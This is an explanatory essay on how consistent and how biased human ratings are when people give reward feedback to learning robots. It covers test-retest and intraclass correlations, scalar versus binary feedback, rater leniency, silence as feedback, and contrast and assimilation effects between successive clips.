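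The *test-retest correlation* measures how closely the second ratings follow a straight line when plotted against the first. Mei's correlation is 1 because subtracting the same amount from every rating doesn't affect it. Subtracting the average of 5 from each of Omar's ratings leaves −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the first viewing and −1, −3, 3 and 1 for the second. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. The squares of each list add up to 20, so his correlation is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. Changes in spread don't affect the correlation either, so it would still be 1 if someone halved every rating the second time.

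The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between clips. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain two versions:

absolute agreement = clip variance ÷ (clip variance + shift variance + noise variance)

consistency = clip variance ÷ (clip variance + noise variance)

For Mei, the estimated variances are 6.67 for the clips, 2 for the shift and 0 for noise. Her consistency is therefore 1, but her absolute agreement is 6.67 ÷ 8.67 = 0.77. Omar's estimated variances are 4 for the clips and 2.67 for noise, so his consistency is 0.60. His absolute agreement is slightly higher, at 0.67, because the standard formula subtracts the shift expected from noise alone, and his average did not shift.

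| Measure | Mei | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement within two points | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 points | 2 points |
| Test-retest correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.67 |

According to Liljequist and colleagues, a consistency value clearly above the absolute agreement value indicates a systematic shift, as in Mei's case, and researchers should then report both. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* instead recommends always using absolute agreement for repeated measurements, because measurements that do not agree are meaningless. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* relies mainly on consistency, because people may learn something between two sessions that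 shifts all their results.

Which teacher is better for a robot, at least on these four clips, depends on how the learning program uses the ratings. If it subtracts 5 from each rating, Omar is better, because Mei's rating of clip C changes from praise (+1) to criticism (−1), while none of Omar's ratings change sign. If it only compares clips with each other, Mei is better, because Mei's ratings give the same answers both times, while Omar's reverse two of the six possible comparisons.

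An intraclass correlation also depends on which clips the researchers chose. If the clips were more alike, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, Omar's correlation would fall from 0.60 to 0.27 even though his noise variance stayed at 2.67. Values from studies with different clips are therefore hard to compare.

Repeated clips can also help researchers decide whose ratings to use. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, had 49 people watch videos of robots moving around rooms, some with people in them, and rate them on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Each survey included five clips twice. The researchers measured self-consistency with a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, 8 were excluded for scoring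 below 0.1, a minimum barely better than chance. The researchers set the minimum low because a few changed answers out of five can make a careful rater look inconsistent. For the same reason, some of the eight may have been careful raters.

### The dispute over scalar and binary feedback

Critics of scalar feedback say that it is noisy and has no obvious line between good and bad. Binary feedback avoids both problems by giving the rater only two options. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say binary feedback is popular because non-experts find it easy to click plus or minus, and they cite evidence that people usually give less than ideal numerical rewards. However, they also criticise binary feedback because people give it unpredictably and stop once the robot has learned the task.

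Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, also argue against learning directly from numbers. They examined ratings that 50 people had given in real time while watching programs learn three game-like tasks. Behaviour that looked similar often received very different ratings, so Ji and Chen convert the ratings into comparisons before training on them. But they used image-analysis software to judge similarity, so the behaviours they compared were not necessarily identical. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also reports that people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar programmed scores, but treats this as a strength because the ratings may capture preferences that the scores miss. Unless people rate the same clip more than once, it is hard to tell whether such differences are noise or preference.

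The case for scalar feedback is that it can show how strongly a teacher approves or disapproves of an action, which a binary label cannot. TAMER and COACH both respond to the size of a rating, so in principle they can use this information.

Yu and colleagues tested whether scalar feedback correlated less strongly than binary feedback with the quantities that learning programs try to estimate. They used rank correlations, which compare the order of the ratings with the order of each quantity. The quantity was the action's advantage for COACH, its rank among the five possible actions for policy shaping, and its normalised Q-value for TAMER (its Q-value divided by the sum of the Q-values of all five actions in that state). The differences between scalar and binary feedback were not significant for COACH (p = 0.81), policy shaping (p = 0.75) or TAMER (p = 0.97).

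These results do not show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. It can be high because the groups are alike or because the study has too few people to detect a difference. With 45 people in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Yu and colleagues do not report an analysis that tests whether the groups are practically equal. Such an analysis would require deciding in advance how small a difference is negligible, then showing that the data rule out anything larger.

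Rank correlation is also a poor test of whether intensity helps. It uses only the order of the ratings, so it ignores how much better the rater thought one clip was than another. Its maximum is also lower for binary feedback, because two labels can't order the clips that share a label. If no two clips were tied on the quantity in question, a perfect binary rater who called exactly the better half of the clips good would reach a correlation of only about 0.87, while a perfect scalar rater could get close to 1. If actual raters reached equal correlations with both kinds of feedback, those who gave scalar feedback fell further short of the maximum for their scale.

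Sessions with scalar feedback averaged 29 minutes and 56 seconds, only 34 seconds longer than sessions with binary feedback, a difference of less than a fifth of a second per clip. Yu and colleagues infer that scalar feedback required little additional effort, but both averages include the consent form, the instructions and ten minutes of video, and people may concentrate harder without taking longer. The robots in the study learned better from scalar than from binary feedback only after a filter called STEADY had rescaled the numbers.

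Comparing two options instead of rating each might also make people more consistent. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with machine translations from German to English. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better of two or said they had no preference. Some items appeared twice. Self-consistency, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected coefficient), averaged 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices. The difference was not significant (p = 0.16), but with so few people it could still be real. Students also found choosing slightly easier (5.7 out of 10 for ease, compared with 4.8 for rating).

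### Where the noise comes from

A rater may click the wrong number. In the button study, each click brought up the next clip, so raters had little chance to notice and correct a slip. Raters can also enter the wrong rating because they misunderstand the controls. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants turned a knob to report perceived risk from 0 to 10 and experienced every driving condition twice so that researchers could check their consistency. One participant misunderstood the knob in the first round, so the researchers could not use those ratings.

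In the button study, the most common result was a change of exactly one point, which suggests that people often changed their minds slightly or drifted a little. Inattention, which produces ratings that have little to do with the clip, does not seem to have been the main problem. If attentive people always repeated the exact number and everyone else clicked at random, corrected agreement would be about the same at every tolerance, since widening the tolerance would add only chance matches. Instead, it rose from 0.18 to 0.44 to 0.63 as the tolerance widened.

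The larger changes give a rough upper limit on the share of raters who clicked at random. Two random clicks would be at least three points apart 59.5% of the time, but only 22.3% of the actual pairs were. If some people had clicked at random throughout and everyone else had stayed within two points, the random group would have made up 0.223 ÷ 0.595 = 37% of raters. The real share is probably smaller, since an attentive person can also change a rating by three points or more. This estimate again assumes that random clicks are spread evenly over the scale.

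Some clips are harder to judge than others. In the bar experiment, agreement between two people fell from 84% for the easiest comparisons to 52% for the hardest. Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether difficult translations or inconsistent raters caused more disagreement. After adjusting for people's different uses of the five-point scale, agreement between raters was 0.28. It rose to 0.51 when they kept only the eight most self-consistent raters, and to 0.32 when they kept all the raters but removed the most disputed translations, keeping at least 70% of the full set. Inconsistent raters therefore seem to have caused more of the disagreement, although the comparison is uneven because it dropped half the raters but at most 30% of the translations.

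A scale may also have more points than a rater can tell apart. If a 6 and a 7 feel the same, the choice between them is close to arbitrary, and the rater's scores will often change by one point, as in the button study. But a small drift would produce the same pattern. Varying the number of points on the scale is one way to test whether it has too many. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports such a test, in which an AI model that interprets images rated a robot opening a drawer on scales with two, three and four levels. Its ratings were most consistent with three levels, but because the rater was a model, this is weak evidence of how many levels a person can distinguish.

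Researchers have measured how inconsistent robot teachers are overall, but the studies discussed here do not measure how much each of these causes contributes. Ji and Chen name fatigue and lapses of attention as sources of noise without measuring them separately. Yu and colleagues report self-agreement by person, not by clip, so their averages do not show whether a few ambiguous movements caused most of the changed ratings. They also repeated each clip only once, to keep people from noticing, and one repeat is too few to distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

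## How people use the same scale differently

A rater who gives the same behaviour the same score every time may still use the scale differently from other raters. Raters can differ in where they centre their scores, how widely they spread them, and which points of the scale they use. The offset and spread introduced earlier describe the first two differences but not the third.

Two invented raters, Nadia and Paul, put five clips in exactly the same order.

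| Clip | Nadia | Paul | Nadia, minus 5 | Paul, minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 6 | 0 | +1 | −5 |
| B | 7 | 1 | +2 | −4 |
| C | 8 | 3 | +3 | −2 |
| D | 9 | 4 | +4 | −1 |
| E (best) | 10 | 7 | +5 | +2 |

Nadia and Paul agree on which clip in every pair is better, but a robot that subtracts 5 from each rating will treat Nadia's ratings of four of the five clips as praise and Paul's as criticism.

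The conflict arises because Nadia's scores average 8 and Paul's average 3. Subtracting each person's average gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for Nadia and −3, −2, 0, 1 and 4 for Paul, so the signs now agree. Paul's scores are still more spread out, which affects how strongly a robot responds. If clips D and E show two actions in the same state, COACH's average update towards the better one is three times as large with Paul's scores as with Nadia's. Stretching Nadia's scores would not make them match Paul's, because he never uses 5 or 6. He may reserve scores above 4 for moves he considers successful.

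These differences do more harm when a robot learns from both people. If Nadia rates some clips and Paul rates others, her 6 for the worst clip is higher than his 4 for the second best, so the robot partly learns which clips Nadia rated.

### How many raters differ

All the raters in the button study saw the same clips, so differences in the robot's behaviour cannot explain differences between their scores. Yu and colleagues compared each rater with the 44 others who gave the same type of feedback. On average, a rater's scores differed significantly from those of 37.1 others (84.4%) with scalar feedback and 25.6 others (58.1%) with binary feedback.

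They used a rank-sum test, which pools two people's scores, ranks them from lowest to highest and adds up each person's ranks. Nadia's and Paul's pooled scores are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the two 7s share rank 6.5. Paul's ranks add up to 16.5 and Nadia's to 38.5. If both people's scores came from the same distribution, each total would average 27.5. The further the totals are from 27.5, the smaller the p-value.

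The test ignores which clip received which score. If Paul reversed his opinions and gave the worst clip a 7 and the best a 0, his ranks would still add up to 16.5. The test can therefore find no difference between two people who disagree about every clip. It can also find a difference between Nadia and Paul even though they agree on the order of all five.

It is also largely insensitive to spread. Suppose one person gives five clips 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and another gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. When all ten scores are ranked together, each person's ranks add up to 27.5, although the first person's scores span the whole scale and the second person's span less than half of it.

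A significant difference need not be large, either. If each test used all 200 ratings from both people, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation could be significant even under the strictest correction for 44 comparisons. For ratings with a standard deviation of 3 points, that is about one point. The calculation assumes that the ratings are independent, but each clip appeared twice and neighbouring clips showed consecutive moves, so 200 ratings contain less information than the test assumes. However, the test also treats the two people's scores as unrelated samples, which makes a small, steady offset harder to detect than if their scores were compared clip by clip. These problems work in opposite directions, so 84.4% is only a rough measure of how many raters differ.

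With binary feedback, the test can compare only how often each person clicked "good". Someone who would give a decent move a 6 and someone who would give it a 9 both click "good", so the difference between them doesn't appear in the data. The lower figure for binary feedback therefore does not mean that those raters agreed more about the robot.

### Leniency, severity and the ends of the scale

Researchers who study surveys and exams have names for these habits. *Leniency* is scoring high in general, *severity* is scoring low in general, *central tendency* is staying near the middle of the scale, and *extreme responding* is favouring its ends. The table shows how each habit could change the scores for five clips.

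| Rater | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C | Clip D | Clip E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Lenient | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Severe | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Central tendency | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Extreme responding | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

After the robot subtracts 5, the lenient rater's score for clip B counts as praise instead of mild criticism, and the severe rater's score for clip D counts as criticism instead of praise. The rater who stays near the middle gives three clips a 5, from which the 2009 version of TAMER learns nothing. The extreme responder praises clip D, which is barely above neutral, as strongly as clip E, so the 11-point scale produces nearly binary feedback.

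*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006) measures how lenient or severe examiners were in a British clinical examination for doctors. Between 2001 and 2004, 1,259 examiners gave 142,030 marks to 10,145 candidates. Two examiners watched each part of the examination together and marked it independently, from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass). Because both saw the same performance, if one regularly gave lower marks, the difference had to come from the examiners. Many examiners worked with several partners, which allowed wider comparisons. If A marks lower than B, and B marks lower than C, all three can be placed on one scale, even if A and C never worked together.

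The analysis used this model:

log-odds of a mark = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − height of the mark − examiner's severity

Candidates accounted for 87% of the variance that the model attributed to these sources, examiners for 12% and tasks for 1%. Examiners' severity followed roughly a bell curve rather than splitting into strict and generous groups. Severity was also fairly stable. Among the 157 examiners who had marked at least 200 candidates, estimates from earlier and later examinations correlated at 0.60.

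Adjusting for severity would have changed the result for only 4.1% of candidates. Each candidate met ten examiners, which must have evened out much of the difference in severity. Homer, who studies medical examinations at the University of Leeds, advises institutions to sample widely from their examiners. A robot with a single teacher has no other ratings to balance that teacher's severity. These examiners had also been trained and used written descriptions of each mark, so untrained people with only a scale from 0 to 10 may well differ more.

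The examination provides much less evidence about central tendency and extreme responding. The model gives each examiner a single number for severity and assumes that the marks are spaced the same way for everyone. An examiner who avoided both 1 and 4 could have average severity, and the habit would appear only as a poor fit between the model and that examiner's marks. About 94% of examiners fitted the model within the recommended range, which suggests that strong habits of this kind were uncommon, but a four-point scale leaves little room for them. For robot teachers, the comparison in the button study does not settle the question either, because a rank-sum test can miss differences in spread.

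### Rewards, punishments and silence

Many robot teachers appear lenient because they reward more than they punish, and good performance does not fully explain this. Knox and Stone found that eight people whose Tetris programs could not clear ten lines per game still gave more positive reward than negative. Most of the people who taught Sophie, the simulated cook, favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before she was behaving correctly.

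Some of these rewards may have been encouragement, but Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing Sophie because she seemed to ignore punishment. Her learning program did not react visibly to one message on its own, so someone who had just punished her might see her carry on as before.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues proposed another reading, in which some teachers criticise by staying silent. Many dog trainers work this way, giving a treat for the right action and nothing for the wrong one. To find out whether people also teach programs this way, they asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Every two seconds, a rat appeared at one of 12 places around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteer could reward the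 dog, punish it or do nothing.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, added experiments with paid workers on Mechanical Turk and varied the picture of the learner. They sorted the training sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. "Mostly rewarded", for example, means the person responded to most correct actions but not to most wrong ones.

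| Trainers and learner | Rewarded and punished | Mostly rewarded | Mostly punished | Rarely responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Crowdworkers, dog | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Crowdworkers, robot | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Crowdworkers, snake | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Crowdworkers, arrow | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Volunteers relied mainly on rewards in 55% of their sessions, whereas crowdworkers who trained the robot did so in 10%. Some volunteers came from online groups for dog trainers, and in the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to rely on rewards. The crowdworkers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. Whether they saw a dog or a robot made no significant difference. The volunteers' 227 sessions came from 105 people, so the table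 counts some people more than once.

What silence means depends on the trainer. Suppose only one of the dog's four directions is correct, so a random move has a 25% chance of being right. The trainer judges 90% of moves correctly and stays silent after 10% of the moves that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong. The probabilities of silence are then:

after a correct move: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

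after a wrong move: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

When this trainer says nothing, the chance that the move was right falls from 25% to 0.25 × 0.18 ÷ (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82), or about 7%. With a trainer who has the opposite habit and mainly punishes, silence raises the chance to 60%. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves, the chance stays at 25%.

Silence carried usable information in the second volunteer study, in which nearly everyone had trained dogs. Loftin and colleagues found that a program that worked out how each trainer used silence learned the right response to all 12 positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a program that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed any training, and the benefit would probably be smaller with crowdworkers, who seldom relied on silence.

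Part of the imbalance in Sophie's rewards might also be due to people staying silent when they disapproved. People sent her an average of 0.77 messages per action, about 70% of them positive. If no action received more than one message, roughly 54% of actions earned a reward, 23% a punishment and 23% nothing. If every silence meant disapproval, the responses would be nearly balanced, but some people may have been silent because they were still making up their minds.

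People seem to favor reward less when they have to respond to every clip. Most raters in the button study gave balanced scores, and people who trained virtual dogs with a slider rewarded and punished about equally. This fits the idea that people stay silent instead of punishing when they can, although the tasks and participants also differed. When a rating is compulsory, someone who would normally withhold a treat has to choose a number instead. If they click 5 to mean "no treat", subtracting the midpoint turns the rating into 0, and the robot treats disapproval as no opinion.

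### Predicting ratings from a questionnaire

If similar people used the scale in similar ways, a robot could adjust to a new teacher after asking a few questions. *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns among 46 passers-by in the atrium of a university building. Each person answered 28 questions about their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and personality. The researchers left out age, gender and cultural background to avoid contributing to discrimination.

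The participants then watched simulated robots assemble a nut and prepare coffee, each at three levels of skill. The robot paused after every 30 actions, and the person had five seconds to click one of five faces, from "very dissatisfied" (−2) to "very satisfied" (+2). The participants gave 4,655 ratings, about 101 each.

Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.563 between the ratings and a reward that a program had derived from expert demonstrations. They counted a rating as accurate if it and the reward were both positive, both neutral or both negative. People's accuracy averaged 52%, and the most accurate person reached 74.5%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with robot experience and 0.16 with educational background.

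The correlations of accuracy with robot experience and education could both be due to chance. Accuracy has only one value per person, and with 46 people a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers consider any correlation above 0.1 notable in comparison with 0.563, but that figure describes thousands of individual ratings. Even if the two correlations are real, robot experience would account for about 6% of the variance in accuracy and education for about 3%.

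The questionnaire looked far more useful when Fang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict ratings. The network predicted the exact rating 32.59% of the time from the computed reward alone, and 55.83% of the time when it also had the questionnaire answers. When it only had to tell positive ratings from negative ones, adding the answers raised its accuracy from 79.35% to 87.03%.

This improvement may also come from how the researchers divided the data. In each of ten rounds, they randomly chose 90% of the ratings for training and tested the network on the remaining 10%. Since they divided the data by rating and not by person, the network had usually trained on about 90 ratings from each person whose other ratings it had to predict. With 28 questions and only 46 people, each person's set of answers was probably unique. If Nadia had taken part, the network could have learned that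 the person with her answers tends to give high ratings, without learning anything about how education or personality affects ratings.

Two further tests could distinguish between these explanations. The first is to train the network on some people and test it on others whose ratings it has never seen. The second is to replace each person's questionnaire answers with an arbitrary identification number. If the number worked as well as the answers, the questionnaire would have served only to identify the rater. Fang and colleagues report neither test. The improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this does not settle the question, because the network could have benefited from identifying raters in every round.

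If the network did only identify people, knowing who gave a rating would have improved predictions by 23 percentage points, so each person must have used the scale fairly consistently within the session. A robot could then learn a familiar teacher's habits from their earlier ratings, without a questionnaire, but it would still have to learn a stranger's habits from scratch.

### What to measure bias against

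Whether a rating counts as biased depends on what it is compared with. Suppose Nadia gives clip C an 8. If a programmed reward, converted to the same scale, gives the clip a 5, Nadia is three points too generous. If other raters give it an average of 9, she is one point too severe. If she gives an 8 to any move that is just good enough, she is not biased by her own standard, and it would be a mistake to treat the three-point difference from the programmed reward as bias.

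A computed reward is a suitable reference for testing whether a robot can recover a task that the researchers have already defined, but it is less suitable for judging whether people's opinions are correct. In the study of passers-by, someone who disliked a jerky movement that the reward scored highly would have counted as inaccurate. An average accuracy of 52% therefore does not mean that people were wrong about half the time. People with robot experience may have appeared slightly more accurate simply because their idea of a good movement was closer to that of the experts who gave the demonstrations.

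Using the group's average requires no programmed reward and helps when a robot combines ratings from several people, but it cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares. In the model of the medical examination, raising every examiner's severity by the same amount and lowering the height of every mark to match would not change any of the predictions. The model can therefore show that one examiner is stricter than another, but not that the whole panel is too strict.

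Averaging ratings is also misleading when raters want different things. In the study of virtual dogs walking to a house, some people rewarded only correct steps and others rewarded any step onto the path. Averaging their scores would produce a rule that neither group followed and make both groups appear biased.

A household robot should do what its owner wants, so the owner's goal is the most relevant reference for judging feedback. Loftin and colleagues define a mistake as feedback that contradicts the behaviour the trainer is trying to teach. They had told everyone what to teach, so they could estimate how often this happened. About 8.5% of the volunteers' rewards and punishments were mistakes, compared with 3.4% in one of the crowdworker experiments. One participant reported mixing up the buttons at first.

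At home, nobody has written the goal down, and the ratings alone may not reveal it. A harsh owner with a good robot and a fair owner with a bad one can give the same low scores. To tell these two cases apart, the robot would need other information, such as which clip the owner considers just good enough.

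## How the clips already seen affect the next rating

A rater's threshold for "good enough" depends partly on what else they have seen the robot do. Suppose Iris is rating the robot arm from the button study. In her first clip the gripper moves away from the button, and in her second it barely moves. She can tell that the second is better, but not whether it deserves a 3 or a 7. A 7 is reasonable if the robot never does better than this, but even a 3 may be generous if it usually presses the button. To choose a number, she has to guess how well the robot will do in the clips she hasn't seen.

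*Scale anchoring* means fixing what the points of a scale stand for. Labels and instructions can do this before the session starts. Without them, raters rely on their expectations and on the first clips. In the button study, the raters had all watched a human press the button, so they knew what success looked like but not how badly the robot might fail.

### How quickly a scale settles

In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) measured how people build a scale from the first things they see. Twenty-seven people sorted whole numbers into five bins, with the smallest on the left. The numbers appeared one at a time in sets of 30, and nobody knew in advance how large they would get. Each person sorted nine sets, for a total of 243.

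After five numbers, 234 of the 243 sets still had at least one empty bin. After ten, 137 did, and after 30, only 19 did. After five numbers, the two end bins were empty 47% of the time, compared with 30% for the middle bins, so people seem to have kept the ends free for something more extreme. Someone rating robot clips who does the same will give the first bad clip a 2 or a 3, even if it turns out to be the worst of the session.

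Early choices also lasted. The correlation between a bin's count after five numbers and its count after 30 ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 across bins. In a second experiment, where 26 people sorted arcs of a circle, the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. Some correlation is automatic because the count after 30 includes the first five. If every placement were independent, the correlation would still be about √(5 ÷ 30) = 0.41. The experiment with numbers is therefore weak evidence that early choices persist, and the one with arcs is better evidence.

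Zhang and colleagues had people sort numbers into bins, and conclude that people need about ten items to form five usable categories. People rating a robot may need more than ten clips, because a 0–10 scale has 11 points and a robot's movement is harder to judge than a number. The people sorting numbers also had help, because the screen showed each bin's current average.

### Position in the range and rank among the clips

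In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, which describes how a set of examples determines the rating of any one of them:

judgement = w × range value + (1 − w) × rank value

The range value is the clip's position between the worst and the best clip:

range value = (quality − lowest quality) ÷ (highest quality − lowest quality)

The rank value is its place when all the clips are lined up from worst to best:

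rank value = (rank from the bottom − 1) ÷ (number of clips − 1)

Both run from 0 to 1. As *Being paid relatively well most of the time* explains, a rater with w = 1 considers only the range, and a rater with w = 0 considers only the rank. *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, a page of research notes, gives the experimental value of w as about 0.5.

Suppose two raters with w = 0.5 both rate a clip of quality 40. One has seen mostly poor clips and the other mostly good ones.

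| Step | Mostly poor clips | Mostly good clips |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities in the set | 10, 20, 30, 40, 90 | 10, 40, 70, 80, 90 |
| Range value | (40 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.375 | (40 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.375 |
| Rank from the bottom | 4th of 5 | 2nd of 5 |
| Rank value | (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.75 | (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.25 |
| Judgement | 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.3125 |
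| Rating out of 10 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

If the raters can only click whole numbers, one gives a 6 and the other a 3. Once 5 is subtracted from each rating, the robot receives +1 from one rater and −2 from the other for the same movement. Both sets have the same best and worst clips, so the difference comes entirely from the movement's rank within each set.

A single extreme clip can matter as much. If the best clip in the first set had a quality of 50 instead of 90, the middling clip would still be fourth of five, but its range value would rise to 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 and its rating would rise from 5.6 to 7.5.

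Two clips are also too few for the formula to give sensible ratings. It gives the worse one a 0 and the better one a 10, whether their qualities are 10 and 90 or 39 and 40. With only one clip, it divides zero by zero. Real raters avoid these problems by using expectations from outside the clips, which the formula omits.

Psychologists have found support for the theory in judgements of sweet drinks, tips, wages and personalities. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' ratings of their universities. However, researchers disagree about the role of rank. Putnam-Farr and Morewedge did not find the expected effect of rank in 2021, but *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* replies that their studies were not designed to test it powerfully. If rank had no influence, both raters in the example above would give the clip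 3.75, and practice clips showing the best and worst behaviour would be enough to make them agree.

### The clip just before

The theory treats all the clips in a set alike, but the most recent one can have a separate effect on the next rating. The new rating may move towards the previous rating (*assimilation*) or away from the previous clip (*contrast*). Psychologists call either pattern a *sequential dependence*. Suppose a clip would earn a 5 on its own but follows one that earned a 9, and its rating shifts by a fifth of the gap. Assimilation raises the rating to 5 + 0.2 × (9 − 5) = 5.8, and contrast lowers it to 5 − 0.2 × (9 − 5) = 4.2.

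Yeates demonstrated contrast in an online experiment with 61 clinicians, randomly divided into three groups. Each group scored the same videos of good, borderline and poor performances by first-year doctors, but in a different order. A good performance earned an average of 5.01 (95% confidence interval 4.79–5.24) when it followed a poor one and 4.36 (4.14–4.60) when it did not. *Are Examiners’ Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?* (Yeates, Moreau and Eva, 2015) reports a smaller effect in real practical examinations. The researchers had expected this because successive candidates differ less than the videos did. The effect was still present after examiners had judged several candidates.

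The main evidence for assimilation comes from examination marking rather than a controlled experiment. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found that markers' scores moved towards the score they had just given. Earlier experiments on essays had found contrast. In one, college students gave mediocre essays significantly higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. The raters in those experiments, much like the people who score robots, were usually untrained and gave few ratings, which is a reason to expect contrast from robot raters too.

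But training alone does not explain the direction. Olympic judges are highly trained, and previous research on gymnastics had found assimilation in their scores. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found contrast in the scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games. Kramer proposes that judges assimilate when two performances seem similar and contrast them when they focus on the differences. Successive moves by the same robot arm look very similar, which on this account favours assimilation. The arguments from training and similarity predict opposite effects, so it would be unwise to correct robot ratings for either effect without measuring it first.

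Where the effect is measurable, a program can remove some of it. If a fifth of the gap always carried over by assimilation, subtracting 0.2 × (9 − 5) from the 5.8 in the example would recover the 5. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, did this with a more flexible model, a conditional random field. They assume that people cannot rate in absolute terms and rely on reference points from recent experience. The model estimates a person's whole series of underlying impressions together, allowing for the influence of each on the next. In two experiments people estimated lengths, so the researchers knew the correct answers. The model reduced the error in people's judgements by more than 20%.

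Lengths can be measured, so a correction to people's judgments of them is easier to check than a correction to their opinions of a robot, which have no measured right answer. Consecutive clips of a robot also tend to be similar in quality, because a robot that is heading the right way often continues to do so. Two high ratings in a row may therefore reflect assimilation or two good moves, and a correction that treats good moves as assimilation will remove real information.

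### What robot studies show

No published experiment appears to have varied the order of a robot's clips and measured the effect on each clip's rating. The button study cannot measure this effect, because nearly every clip followed the same clip both times. If a poor move made the next one look better, it probably did so both times, and the study counted the similar ratings as consistency.

The closest evidence comes from *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), a pilot study of whether people give a cute robot more praise than it deserves. Fourteen people judged recordings of the same robot with two different faces, one with large eyes set low and one with small eyes set high. For each face, they watched four attempts to pick up and move a soft toy, two of them successful, and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative.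 They also rated the robot as a whole and its cuteness on five-point scales.

The first robot that people saw received an average overall rating of 3.86, and the second received 3.35. These ratings are opinions of the robot, not of individual clips, which received binary feedback. Eggers and colleagues report the difference as a possible confounding factor but did not test it. With 14 people and the reported standard deviations of 0.86 and 1.44, the difference would be statistically significant only if people's first and second ratings correlated above about 0.8. A broken gripper also lowered some participants' opinion of the robot. The study is too small to show that people generally rate the second robot half a point lower.

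The cuteness ratings are more informative about how order works:

| Face | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Cute | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| Plain | 3.14 | 2.43 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 1.86 |

People rated the cute robot as cuter when they had already seen the plain one, and the plain robot as plainer when they had already seen the cute one. This is consistent with a contrast effect, and Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. Among people who had no other robot to compare with, the average ratings of the two faces differed by only 0.57 points. However, each average comes from just seven people.

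People sometimes judge later trials more favorably than earlier ones. In *Dancing with REEM-C* (2024), people danced with a humanoid robot that led them with different signals, then chose the best and worst trial in each block. They chose later trials as best more often (a correlation of 0.751 between a trial's position and the number of times it was chosen). Order also had more effect than the robot's signals on how confident people were about which step to take, although the signals had more effect on comfort. The dancers may have improved with practice. Someone who watches recordings gets no better at the robot's task, so this result is weak evidence about clip ratings, but it shows that order can have a larger effect than the thing a study set out to compare.

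### Giving raters a standard in advance

The best remedy depends on why contrast happens. *Comparatively salient* (Yeates) considers two explanations. Earlier performances may shift the assessor's internal scale, as range-frequency theory predicts, or they may change which features stand out. After a jerky clip, for example, a rater may notice smoothness and forget to check whether the gripper is moving the right way. Fixing the scale would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. A written list of what to judge seems more useful for the second.

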